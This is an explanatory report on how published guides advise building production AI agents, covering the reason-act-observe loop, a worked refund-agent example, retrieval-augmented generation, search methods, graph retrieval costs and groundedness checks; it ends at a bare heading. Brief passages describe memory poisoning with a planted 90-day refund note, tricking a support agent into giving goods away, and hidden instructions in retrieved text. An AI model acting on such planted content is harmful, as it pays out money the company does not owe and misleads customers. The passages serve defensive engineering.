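# How guides to building AI agents advise moving from prototype to production: grounding, observability and safety

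## What agent-building guides are and how an agent works

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with tools such as a database search or a payment function. Since late 2024, AI laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies have published guides to building agents. Much of their advice is about moving from a prototype, which works in demonstrations, to production, where customers or staff depend on the system.

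### Agents, workflows, tools and runs

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He took the title of his note from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang that he thought did better. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

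Schluntz and Zhang, of Anthropic, separate workflows from agents. In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps, even if a language model performs some of them, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and chooses tools as it goes. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, draws much the same distinction in its *Generative AI Lens*. In its example of a workflow, a model judges whether a document is simple or complex, and code then sends it down one of two set paths. Anthropic and AWS both use "agentic" for workflows as well as agents, so a product sold as agentic may contain no agent in the narrower sense. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "workflow" more broadly, for any sequence of steps that leads to the user's goal, including one an agent works out for itself. Anthropic's narrower definition is more useful because it shows whether code or the model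 decides the steps.

An engineer can list and test every path through a workflow but not through an agent, because the model picks each step only after the previous one returns a result. Schluntz and Zhang therefore advise teams to use the simplest design that does the job, often a single call to a model with some retrieved text and a few examples. OpenAI reserves agents for work that needs nuanced judgement, relies on rules that have become too hard to maintain, or involves a lot of free text.

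OpenAI builds an agent from a model, tools and instructions. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call to fetch information or change something. To call a tool, the model produces structured text that names the tool and supplies the inputs. Ordinary code then reads that text, makes the call and passes the result back to the model. Instructions are the developer's standing directions in plain language, covering the agent's role, procedure and limits. OpenAI suggests basing them on a company's existing operating procedures and support scripts, tying every step to a specific action, and covering awkward cases such as a customer who leaves out information.

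The wording of tools matters as much as the wording of instructions. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a test made from real software bug reports, it spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. After the model moved to a different folder, it kept making mistakes with file paths given relative to the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

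A run is one execution of an agent, from the initial request to the end. In OpenAI's development kit, a run is a loop in which the software calls the model repeatedly until the model either replies without calling a tool or calls a tool reserved for final output. Developers commonly add other exit conditions, such as an error or a maximum number of turns. A run's trajectory is its sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results.

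### The reason-act-observe loop

Google Cloud's *Startup technical guide* describes the loop most concretely. The pattern is called ReAct, from "reason" and "action", and comes from a 2023 conference paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. The model first assesses the goal and the current state in writing (reason). It then selects a tool and calls it (act). The tool's output is added to the text the model reads next (observe), and the cycle starts again.

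In Google's worked example, a customer asks a company for a refund. The agent has three tools: a search over the company's internal documents, a lookup in the customer database, and a function that pays refunds.

| Pass | Reason | Act | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer depends on the company's refund rules. | Search the internal documents for "refund policy". | Full refunds on all products within 30 days of purchase. |
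| 2 | The rule turns on the purchase date, which the customer database holds. | Fetch the order with the customer's ID. | Purchase date: 20 July 2025. |
| 3 | Today is 29 July 2025, so 9 days have passed, within the 30-day limit. | Call the refund function with the order number and the amount. | Success. |

The agent then tells the customer that the refund has gone through and that the money should arrive within three to five business days.

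Other companies use different words for the same cycle. *A developer's guide to production-ready AI agents* (Patlolla and Nawalgaria, 2026) calls it "think, act, observe". Schluntz and Zhang describe agents as models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their surroundings, and they emphasize observation most. A model that waits for each result can correct its course, whereas planning all three passes in advance would require it to guess the policy and the date.

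This simple example contains most of the problems that the guides address. Only the third tool changes anything outside the agent, but a mistake in either of the two lookups can lead to a wrong payment at pass 3. If the search had returned an outdated policy with a 60-day limit, the agent could have followed it correctly at every later step and still paid refunds the company did not owe. The order lookup takes a customer's ID and returns one order, which works only if the customer has one order or the agent can pick the right one. The trajectory includes no check that the person asking is the customer, or that the company has not already refunded the purchase. The promise of three to five business days appears in none of the tool results that Google shows. The model may have taken it from its instructions, or may have generated it as a typical line in a refund message.

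A programmer could handle the case in the table with four fixed steps in code: look up the limit, fetch the date, subtract and pay. The subtraction would then be right every time. By Schluntz and Zhang's rule of thumb, this case calls for a workflow rather than an agent. An agent becomes useful when customers' requests do not fit the table, such as when one wants to return half an order or writes on day 31 about a parcel that arrived late. Nobody has specified the right answers to these requests beforehand. OpenAI lists refund approval among its examples of complex decision-making because it involves such exceptions and depends on context.

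### Who publishes the guides

Google released the startup guide on 8 October 2025. *Want to get building production-ready AI agents?* (Quinonez and Sheikh, 2025) introduced it to startups along with an offer of up to $350,000 in cloud credits. The guide relies on Google's own products throughout, especially its Agent Development Kit, a framework for writing agents in code, but it also names independent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. Google's download page, *An in-depth guide for startups building AI agents*, has a form for a business email address, telephone number, job title and company, so the guide also helps Google find customers. Its model recommendations, from the Gemini 2.5 family, are already dated, but its description of the loop is still current.

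A second Google guide, *Prototype to Production*, is for more specialised readers: machine-learning engineers, system architects and the staff who keep software running. Kartakis, Hernandez Larios and colleagues (2025) wrote it in November as the last part of a five-day course on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists. Patlolla and Nawalgaria introduced the course guides to a wider public in February 2026.

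OpenAI's guide is for product and engineering teams building their first agent, and the company says it drew the advice from numerous customer deployments. The guide is undated, but it recommends o1 and o3-mini as advanced models, which suggests it was written in the first half of 2025. It ends by inviting readers to contact the company.

Anthropic's post dates from December 2024 and draws on work with dozens of teams. One example now mentions Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, models from the autumn of 2025, so the company has edited the post since. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to use fewer layers of software, which is some evidence that they were not simply selling complexity, although Anthropic earns money from every model call either way. In September and October 2025, Anthropic added engineering posts on narrower subjects: writing tools for agents, managing the text an agent's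 model reads, packaging specialist knowledge as "skills", and replacing some permission requests with stronger technical limits.

A later guide for business readers, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, is much closer to a brochure. It opens with customers' successes, including a support agent for financial firms that resolves 80 to 90% of queries, but doesn't explain how anyone measured them. However, it also advises against using a single agent where the answer has to be perfect on the first try, every time, which a pure sales document would leave out.

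AWS has spread its guidance over several documents. In *Foundations of agentic AI on AWS*, Sempf (2025) defines an agent as an entity that perceives its environment, reasons about its state and acts with intent, which is broad enough that software without a language model could qualify. A separate guide, *Operationalizing agentic AI on AWS*, is for enterprise architects, engineering leads and strategists. The undated *Agentic AI Lens* supplements AWS's general checklist for cloud systems, and AWS describes its contents as the collective experience of teams who have run agents in production.

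Governments began publishing guides to agents in 2026. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May and a further update on 5 June. The new version counts access controls, guardrails (checks outside the main model that can block or change what passes through), human approvals and logging among an agent's core components, whereas the earlier version treated them separately. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reported that the government added a starter kit for testing agents in October, after reports of agents acting in unintended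 ways. Singapore has a public interest in agents, but it is not neutral about adoption, since MDDI wants space for innovation as well as guardrails.

The other main government text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced it on 1 May. The agencies sell no cloud services, and their tone is noticeably colder. They sort the dangers into five groups, from excessive privileges to unclear accountability, and ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs automating with an agent, or needs doing at all.

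These publishers agree on a good deal, but they are not independent of one another. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from Schluntz and Zhang's post, and Google contributed a case study to version 1.5. The company guides rest mostly on what their staff saw while helping customers, and customers who paid for help and reached production are not a fair sample of everyone who tried. When the guides all recommend the same safeguard, that shows it is common practice, but separate evidence is needed to show that it works.

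### Why a working demonstration is not a production system

The best-known number in this literature has the same weakness. Kartakis and colleagues write that roughly 80% of the effort of getting an agent into production goes into infrastructure, security and validation rather than the agent's "core intelligence". They say they consistently observe this with customers, but they cite no published study and do not explain how they measured effort or how many customers they had in mind. Google also sells the infrastructure in question. The figure is best read as a warning from experienced engineers to beginners that the demonstration is the small part of the job, and it is not reliable enough for planning a budget. There are good reasons for the warning itself.

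An agent's behaviour varies because the model chooses its steps as it goes, so the same request can lead to different steps on different days. AWS calls unexpected behaviour inevitable. Quinonez and Sheikh conclude that standard unit tests, which check one piece of code against one expected result, are not enough. Kartakis and colleagues write that an agent can pass 100 unit tests of its tools and still fail because it chose the wrong tool. Errors also accumulate over a run. If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a run of three steps goes right about 86% of the time (0.95³) and a run of ten steps about 60%. Real agents sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so this calculation overstates the failure rate for some tasks, but it explains how a short demonstration can look reliable while a longer job often fails.

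An agent's state is the information the system keeps from one moment to the next. A demonstration can start without any stored information each time, but a production agent may have to remember a conversation, a customer's preferences and its own past actions, for thousands of people, without mixing them up. Google Cloud recommends separate stores for long-term knowledge, the conversation in progress and a durable record of actions taken. The refund agent needs that record to avoid paying twice. If the same customer asks again on 30 July, 10 days after the purchase, the rule still allows a refund, and only a record of the previous day's payment, together with a step that checks it, prevents a second payment. Kartakis and colleagues warn of "memory poisoning", where false information in an agent's memory corrupts later interactions. For example, a customer who planted a note about a special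 90-day refund period could profit from it on every later visit.

An agent's cost is harder to predict than that of ordinary software because it depends on the path the agent takes. Providers commonly charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and in a simple loop each new call sends the model the whole record of the run so far. Suppose the instructions and request take up 2,000 tokens and every pass adds 500. A run of four calls uses 11,000 input tokens, while a run of twenty uses 135,000, about twelve times as many for five times the calls. Caching, which stores and reuses text the model has already processed, lowers the bill. Kartakis and colleagues recommend it along with budgets. They warn that without monitoring, a company may find a large bill after a weekend and not know what caused it.

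Lastly, an agent's actions have real effects in production. The refund function in a demonstration can be a stub that returns "success" and moves no money, but once it is connected to a payment system, it pays anyone who persuades the agent to call it. Kartakis and colleagues warn of business failures such as someone tricking a customer service agent into giving products away, or a user reaching a confidential database through an agent because a developer set up authentication wrongly.

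The companies and the security agencies disagree about how much of this risk to accept. OpenAI suggests refund approval as a promising job for an agent, with a person overseeing large refunds until confidence in the agent grows. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A refund agent reads customer records and pays out money. A company could perhaps follow the agencies' advice by capping refunds at a small sum and showing the agent only the relevant order, but the agent in Google's example has no such limits.

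## Grounding answers in retrieved information

A language model that answers from its training alone has no access to a company's current refund policy and may produce a plausible but false one. Grounding ties the model's output to a source that people can check. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model as material for its answer. The refund agent used RAG on its first pass, when it searched the internal documents and found the 30-day rule.

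### The pipeline from document to answer

A RAG system carries out the first five steps below before anyone asks a question, and again whenever the documents change. The last four run for every question.

1. Ingest: the system copies in source material such as policy pages, manuals and product descriptions.
2. Parse: software extracts the text from each file, with whatever headings, tables and dates it can recognise.
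3. Split: the system cuts the text into passages, which developers call chunks. In a typical setup, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026), in *Keyword search is all you need*, used passages of 300 tokens, each overlapping the next by 20%.
4. Embed: a separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Theirs had 1,024 numbers.
5. Index: a vector database stores the embeddings and arranges them for fast searching.
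6. Embed the query: the same embedding model turns the user's question into a list of numbers. Lists from two different embedding models are not comparable, so a company that changes models has to embed every passage again.
7. Retrieve: the database returns the passages whose embeddings lie closest to the question's. Subramanian and colleagues took up to five.
8. Re-rank: a slower and more accurate model reorders those passages and drops the weakest.
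9. Generate: the language model reads the question and the remaining passages, and writes an answer that cites them.

Google Cloud notes that the same steps work for images and other kinds of data.

A mistake at an early step carries through to the answer. If a document is split between "full refunds within 30 days" and "except on sale items", a search may return the rule without its exception. Overlapping passages make this less likely but don't rule it out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, point out that better reasoning later cannot recover evidence that the search has filtered out. The citations in step 9 let a reader look up the source, but a separate check is needed to confirm that the source supports the sentence. Retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions that the model follows by mistake.

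### How vector search measures similarity

In Google Cloud's example, a shoe company's customer asks for something "good for people with wide feet". An ordinary database query for that exact phrase finds nothing, because the catalogue describes the shoes as "extra wide". A vector search can find them because embedding models place texts with similar meanings close together.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query *q* and a passage *p*:

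cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Here *q* · *p* is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |*q*| is the length of *q*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a closer match.

Suppose embeddings had only three entries. The question "Can I get my money back?" has the embedding (1, 2, 2), a passage on refunds has (2, 1, 2), and a passage on opening hours has (2, 2, −1). Each embedding has a length of 3, because the squares of its entries add up to 9. To find the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the search multiplies their matching entries, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two lengths, which here is 9. The refund passage scores (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89, and the opening hours passage scores (2 + 4 − 2)/9, or 0.44, so the search ranks the refund passage first. Doubling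 every entry in the refund passage's embedding to get (4, 2, 4) would leave its score at 0.89, because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of an embedding, not its length.

A high similarity score shows that two texts are about similar things, but it doesn't show whether either is true or current. An old policy with a 60-day limit and a new one with a 30-day limit differ by one number, so their embeddings are likely to be almost identical and a search could return either. To prevent this, someone has to remove old documents from the index or record dates so that the system can filter by them.

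Comparing a question with millions of passages one by one would be slow, so vector databases usually run an approximate search. This search examines only the most promising regions of the index and occasionally misses a close match.

Keyword search is older than semantic search and needs no embeddings. Its standard scoring method, BM25, ranks a passage higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. It finds names, product codes and error messages well, but it misses a catalogue entry for wide shoes if the customer's query shares no words with it.

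Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the two lists. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge them, gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in. A passage ranked first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, while a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores about 0.016.

### Retrieving widely, then re-ranking

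Recall is the share of all relevant passages that a search returns, and precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant. Returning more passages usually raises recall and lowers precision. Google Cloud therefore advises developers to fetch more passages than the model needs and then have a language model or a specialised re-ranking service pick the best.

Suppose the store holds four passages that bear on a question:

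| Step | Passages returned | Relevant ones among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search, top 5 | 5 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Vector search, top 50 | 50 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/50 = 0.08 |
| Top 50, re-ranked down to 5 | 5 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

A re-ranker can do better than the first search because it processes the question and a passage together, whereas the embedding model processed the passage before anyone asked the question. Processing every pair is fast enough for 50 passages but too slow for a million. The table shows an ideal case. A real re-ranker sometimes drops a relevant passage, and it cannot restore one missing from the first 50.

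Giving the model all 50 passages would avoid that risk, but at 300 tokens each they would use 15,000 tokens instead of 1,500. The extra text can also make answers worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lower performance even when the model has retrieved the right evidence, which may explain why RAG systems often stop improving as developers add documents.

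*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of re-ranking on two collections. For simple factual questions about novels written before the twentieth century, re-ranking raised the recall of evidence from 61% to 83%. For medical guidelines, where the first search already found 86% of the evidence, it added less than two percentage points. The accuracy of answers about the novels rose much less than recall did, from 58.8% to 60.9%.

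### Adding a graph of relations

Google Cloud describes grounding as a progression from RAG to GraphRAG and then to agentic RAG. It says plain RAG treats knowledge as a collection of disconnected facts. For example, someone might ask which products contain a part from a supplier that has announced a recall. One document names the supplier's faulty part and another lists the parts in each product, but plain RAG may miss both because neither closely resembles the question.

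GraphRAG adds a knowledge graph, in which the nodes are entities such as suppliers, parts and products, and the links are the relations between them. To build the graph, a language model typically lists the entities and relations mentioned in every passage. To answer a question, the system finds the nodes that match it and follows their links, for example from supplier to part to product. Google Cloud gives the example of a medical assistant that has to connect symptoms to causes and causes to treatments. Microsoft's version also groups related nodes into communities and has a model summarize each one, to help answer questions about a whole collection of documents.

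All that reading takes a lot of computation. *GraphRAG-Bench* (2025) reports that building one such graph took 79.9 million tokens and a little over three hours. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) estimated that a collection the size of Wikipedia would require 37 billion input tokens and 18 billion output tokens, so they left graph methods out of their large-scale test. The company also has to update the graph as its documents change.

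Whether the graph repays this cost depends on the question. Xiang and colleagues compared plain RAG with seven systems that add a graph or similar structure. The table gives the accuracy of three of them, in per cent:

| System | Simple facts, novels | Multi-step reasoning, novels | Simple facts, medical | Multi-step reasoning, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG with re-ranking | 60.9 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
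| HippoRAG2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |

HippoRAG2 matched plain RAG on simple facts and beat it on questions that require combining several facts, by ten points on the novels and three on the medical texts. Its prompts were only slightly longer, at about 1,000 tokens per question against 879. Microsoft GraphRAG used 38,707 tokens per question in its local search mode and did worse than plain RAG in three of the four comparisons. Two systems labeled "GraphRAG" can differ more from each other than from plain RAG, so the label is too broad to recommend or reject.

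Other comparisons also have mixed results. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) found graph methods typically more accurate than plain RAG, though not on every question. *LinearRAG* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that graph systems find somewhat more of the evidence but also retrieve more irrelevant text. Of the text they retrieved, 37 to 55% was relevant, compared with 63% for plain RAG. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the original evaluation of GraphRAG used a language model as judge, with no correct answers to compare against. When researchers do use correct answers, the version with community summaries generally does worse than plain RAG. A better graph may not be enough to change this. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), using a stronger model to extract relations generally improved the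 graph system's scores but did not change the overall comparison.

*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval systems on 20 documents and 120 questions that required comparing or combining documents, which should favour graphs. Model calls cost $0.14 for plain RAG and $0.95 for LightRAG, a popular graph system. With up to 20 documents in each of the four subject areas instead of five, LightRAG cost $14.61. The team's own system, EffiRAG, uses a graph only to locate passages and then answers from the original text, at $0.41. A model acting as judge preferred EffiRAG to plain RAG on 58 questions and plain RAG on 15, with no consistent preference on the rest. It preferred EffiRAG to LightRAG by 93 to 7. LightRAG therefore did worse than plain RAG against the same rival, at nearly seven times the cost. EffiRAG's margin of victory needs some caution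 because its developers ran the test and relied on a model's preferences, but they had no obvious reason to favour plain RAG over LightRAG.

### Letting the agent direct the search

A standard RAG pipeline searches once and answers from whatever it retrieves. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it cannot decide whether to search, judge whether the results are sufficient, rephrase a failed query, or combine several searches. In agentic RAG, search is a tool inside the agent's loop, so the agent can do all four.

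A customer might ask for a refund on day 31 because the parcel arrived late. One search for "refund policy" returns the 30-day limit, and a standard pipeline would probably refuse the refund. An agent could search again for "late delivery", find that the 30-day period starts when the parcel arrives, and fetch the delivery date from the order system, but only if it detects that the first passage doesn't cover deliveries. An agent that is free to skip searches may also mistake a typical refund policy from its training for the company's own. A developer can remove that risk by requiring a search for every policy question.

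Google Cloud calls agentic RAG the most powerful approach to grounding. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) tested it against a fixed pipeline with extra components such as routing and re-ranking, and neither was better throughout. The agent wrote queries that matched the documents better. It was also better at recognising what users wanted in narrow, well-structured domains, but the fixed pipeline did this more reliably in broad or noisy ones. The pipeline's re-ranker selected useful documents better than the agent did. The agent cost up to 3.6 times as much because of its extra reasoning and repeated tool calls. The paper advises developers to consider combining the two, which could mean letting the agent write the queries and a re-ranker choose among the results.

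Splitting the search among several agents adds further cost, and the evidence for it is weaker. *MARO* (2026) notes that several papers reporting gains from multi-stage or multi-agent RAG rely on single evaluation runs. It also cites a test on agricultural questions in which teams of agents did worse than a single agent.

### Live lookups

An index holds each document as it stood when the system last ingested it, so it is a poor source for facts that change quickly. In Google Cloud's example, a customer asks whether the new SolarFlare runners are in stock. The agent first uses vector search to identify the shoe, which helps when the customer's description is vague. It then calls a function named `check_inventory` with the product's ID, and the inventory system returns the current count, 82 pairs. Every sale changes that number, so an index rebuilt overnight could be wrong by the time a customer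 asks.

Lookups are also more exact. A vector search normally returns the nearest passages even if none of them answers the question, while a lookup by product ID should return the right record or an error. The purchase date in the refund example came from a lookup because the agent needed the date of one specific order, and a passage about similar orders would have been useless.

Caching can make grounded answers out of date. *Beyond the prototype*, an undated Google post about production agents, recommends storing answers and reusing them for similar questions to save time and money. A stored answer to "What is your refund policy?" stays correct until the policy changes. For stock levels, caching would bring back the out-of-date answers that the lookup was meant to prevent, so developers need to keep such questions out of the cache or make the stored answers expire quickly.

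### Fine-tuning and stored memories

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a company's own examples, such as thousands of resolved support tickets. Google Cloud warns that fine-tuning "is not grounding" because it adapts a model's style and refines its knowledge of a task, while grounding connects the model to data that someone can verify. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model, so there is no passage to cite. If the company's refund limit drops from 30 days to 14, updating a grounded system means replacing one document, while a fine-tuned model needs more training and may still give the old limit because thousands of old tickets contained it. The two methods can work together, with fine-tuning for the tone of the replies and retrieval for the facts.

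An agent's memory of past sessions works much like RAG. After a conversation ends, Google Cloud's Memory Bank uses a model to extract key facts, such as "user prefers non-stop flights", and stores them. In a later session, the agent retrieves relevant facts by similarity search. *Beyond the prototype* advises running the extraction in the background.

A policy document has an owner who is responsible for it, while a memory is a model's summary of what a user once said. Even if nobody has deliberately poisoned the memory, the user may have been mistaken, the model may have misunderstood, or the user's preference may have changed since. An agent can therefore reasonably rely on memory for a customer's shoe size, but it should always take the refund period from the policy.

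Retrieving memories is also harder when the answer is spread over several conversations. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 116 questions about long chat histories, most of which ran to dozens of sessions. Using keyword search, five models in the same agent software correctly answered 92 to 100% of questions about something the assistant had said in a single session, but 69 to 84% of those that required combining facts from several sessions.

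### Comparing vector search, keyword search and long contexts

Google Cloud claims that RAG significantly reduces the risk of output that leads to wrong actions, and that vector databases make searches "lightning-fast", but its chapter on grounding gives no figures for accuracy or speed. *Beyond the prototype* presents semantic search as an advance on keyword matching, also without figures. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the accuracy claim, but gives much less support to the idea that vector search is generally better than keyword search, at least when an agent does the searching.

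Zeng and colleagues provide some of the missing figures. On three sets of questions that require several facts, a model without retrieval was right 51% of the time on average, as judged by another model. An agent with hybrid search, which merges keyword and vector results, reached 81% on small collections of text and 72% on the whole of Wikipedia. But MA-RAG, a more elaborate system with several agents, scored only 45% on Wikipedia, below the model without retrieval.

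The main experiment replaced the hybrid search with keyword search alone. The agent could require, exclude or combine words with AND, OR and NOT, and otherwise worked the same way. On Wikipedia, keyword search scored 71.7% and the hybrid 71.6%, but the keyword index took 1.3 hours to build, against 52 hours for the hybrid. The hybrid led by about two points on the small collections. It also led by about three points on Wikipedia when a much smaller model ran the searches, which suggests that keyword search depends on a model good enough to produce the right search terms.

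Zeng and colleagues then removed the passages that contained the answers, so the agent should have declined to answer. It gave an unsupported wrong answer 12.8% of the time with hybrid search and 8.3% with keyword search. They attribute the difference to what each search returns when the answer is missing. Repeated keyword searches that find nothing are a clear sign that the information isn't there, whereas a hybrid search may still return passages on a related topic that the model can use to put together an answer. For an agent that pays refunds, the difference in wrong answers may matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

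Sen and colleagues, at PricewaterhouseCoopers, compared vector search with grep, a basic tool that finds exact text patterns. They tested both in ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agent's loop. When the search results went straight into the model's context, grep scored higher in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the harness saved the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search scored higher in five. That change alone lowered the grep score of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex from 93% to 55%.

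Several details weaken the case for grep. In the team's own harness, even the grep-only runs started with 15 results from a vector search. The questions were often about exact dates, counts and preferences, which suit text matching. In a second experiment, vector search was often ahead, and some scores changed a lot from the first experiment for what appears to be the same setup. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second. A difference that large makes most of the gaps between grep and vector search hard to trust. The study is better evidence that the surrounding software can matter as much as the search method than it is for grep.

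Li and colleagues gave an agent ordinary command-line tools to search and read the raw files, with no index. On 830 difficult research questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80% correctly this way, against 69% with a vector search tool, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The agent with raw files correctly answered 176 questions that the vector search agent missed. In 142 of those, vector search had found at least one of the right documents, so the benefit came mostly from closer reading and follow-up searches within documents.

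The method failed more often as the collection grew. On 100 questions, doubling the collection from about 100,000 documents to 200,000 cut accuracy by 13.6 points and more than doubled the number of tool calls. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. A company with a few thousand policy pages could reasonably try an agent with plain file search before paying for a vector database, but a company with millions of documents needs an index.

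Subramanian and colleagues at AWS reached a similar result with an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. On five document sets, an agent with keyword tools achieved 88% to 95% of the vector system's average scores, depending on the measure. On company financial reports, the agent was correct 30 to 33% of the time, compared with 24% for the vector system, though neither rate would be acceptable in production.

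Developers can also skip retrieval and give the model whole documents. With a 100,000-token manual, the input for each question costs about 67 times as much as it would with five 300-token passages, before any saving from caching. *RAGSmith* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which reading the full source beat RAG on some tests, but RAG remained much cheaper. It also describes systems that try retrieval first and read everything only when they need to. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason over long inputs beat both simple and agentic RAG on a long-document test, though this was the authors' own model.

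Longer contexts also reduce the need for elaborate pipelines. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) retrieved passages in one step and put them back in their original order before the model read them. Their method matched or beat two multi-stage systems on several tests. The simplest choice for the refund agent may be to skip search and put the whole two-page refund policy in its instructions, so that the 30-day rule is never split from its exceptions.

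## Checking whether a grounded answer is right

A grounded answer can go wrong in four ways: the search may find the wrong material, the search may find too little, the model may write something the material does not support, or the material itself may be false, out of date or about a different case. Guides often don't separate these problems. For example, Google Cloud's startup guide uses a single test item to check both whether an answer is correct and whether it is based on what the agent gathered, although an answer can pass either check and fail the other.

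| Question | How the refund agent could fail |
|---|---|
| Did the search find the right material? | It returns the delivery policy instead of the refund policy. |
| Is the material sufficient? | It gives the 30-day limit, but the agent has no purchase date. |
| Does the answer follow from the material? | The agent promises the money by Friday, which no source mentions. |
| Is the material true, current and applicable? | The policy page is out of date, or the order belongs to another customer. |

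### How a groundedness check works

A groundedness check tests only whether the answer follows from the retrieved text. Software splits the answer into claims, compares each one with the text, and reports the share that the text supports.

Suppose the refund agent replies: "We give full refunds within 30 days of purchase. You bought your shoes on 20 July. That was 9 days ago. Your refund has gone through. The money will reach you by Friday." The policy page supports the first claim, the order record and today's date support the next two, and the payment function's result supports the fourth. Nothing supports the fifth, so the reply scores 4/5, or 0.8.

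The score gives every claim the same weight. A reply with the wrong refund period and four correct claims would also score 0.8, although that mistake could cost the company far more than a bad guess about Friday. Developers therefore need the result for each claim as well as the overall score.

Google sells a check of this kind as an API, a service that other software can call. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the developer sends an answer of up to 4,096 tokens along with up to 200 reference passages, which Google calls "facts". The service returns a support score from 0 to 1, citations for the supported claims and, on request, a score for each claim. The check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can check every reply before showing it.

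The service treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences such as "Here is what I found", which contain nothing to check. A partly supported sentence counts as unsupported. In one example, an answer about *Titanic* names the right director in its first sentence, then lists Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the film's stars. Only Winslet was in the film, so the second sentence gets no citation and the answer scores 0.54. The score is a rough estimate of the share of claims that are supported, which here is 0.5.

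Its citations also need checking. In another of Google's sample results, the claim that *Titanic* came out in 1997 cites a passage that doesn't contain the year, although a different passage gives it twice. The error may be in the documentation rather than the service.

The startup guide recommends the service for verifying that answers rest on "grounded, up-to-date info", but the documentation supports only the claim about grounding. The service compares an answer with the passages the developer supplies and does not test whether those passages are true or recent. The documentation also does not describe any search for passages that count against a claim. If one passage offers full refunds within 30 days and another excludes sale items, the first is enough to support the sentence "We give full refunds within 30 days".

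The guide's illustration of a grounded answer contains an error. The figure shows a question about the Euro 2024 football championship, a Google search, and the reply that Spain won, "defeating England 1:2 in the final". Spain won 2–1. An illustrator, rather than a model, may have made the mistake. Under Google's rule, the whole sentence should count as unsupported, even though it names the right winner and opponent. A checker might still accept it if a search result had listed England's score first.

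### Wrong refunds from fully supported answers

Suppose a customer asks for a refund 45 days after buying shoes, and the agent retrieves the outdated page with the 60-day limit instead of the current 30-day rule. It looks up the correct purchase date and writes: "You can return shoes within 60 days. You bought yours 45 days ago. You qualify for a refund." Every sentence follows from the retrieved text, so the reply scores 1.0 even though the current rule doesn't allow the refund.

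An agent can also give a grounded but wrong answer by applying the current policy to the wrong order. If it looks up another customer with the same name, or a more recent order from the right customer, it gets a real record with a real date. Checking the reply against that record won't reveal the mistake. Ordinary code can detect another customer's order by comparing the customer number on the order with the logged-in user's account.

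An agent that takes actions also needs its reasons checked before it acts. In Google's refund example, the agent pays on its third pass and then writes to the customer, so a check on the final reply would run after the payment. The software needs to check the reasons for the payment, such as "the purchase was 9 days ago", before it calls the payment function. The guide suggests that agents call grounding checks as tools, but describes these checks as tests of the final answer.

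### When the retrieved text is not enough

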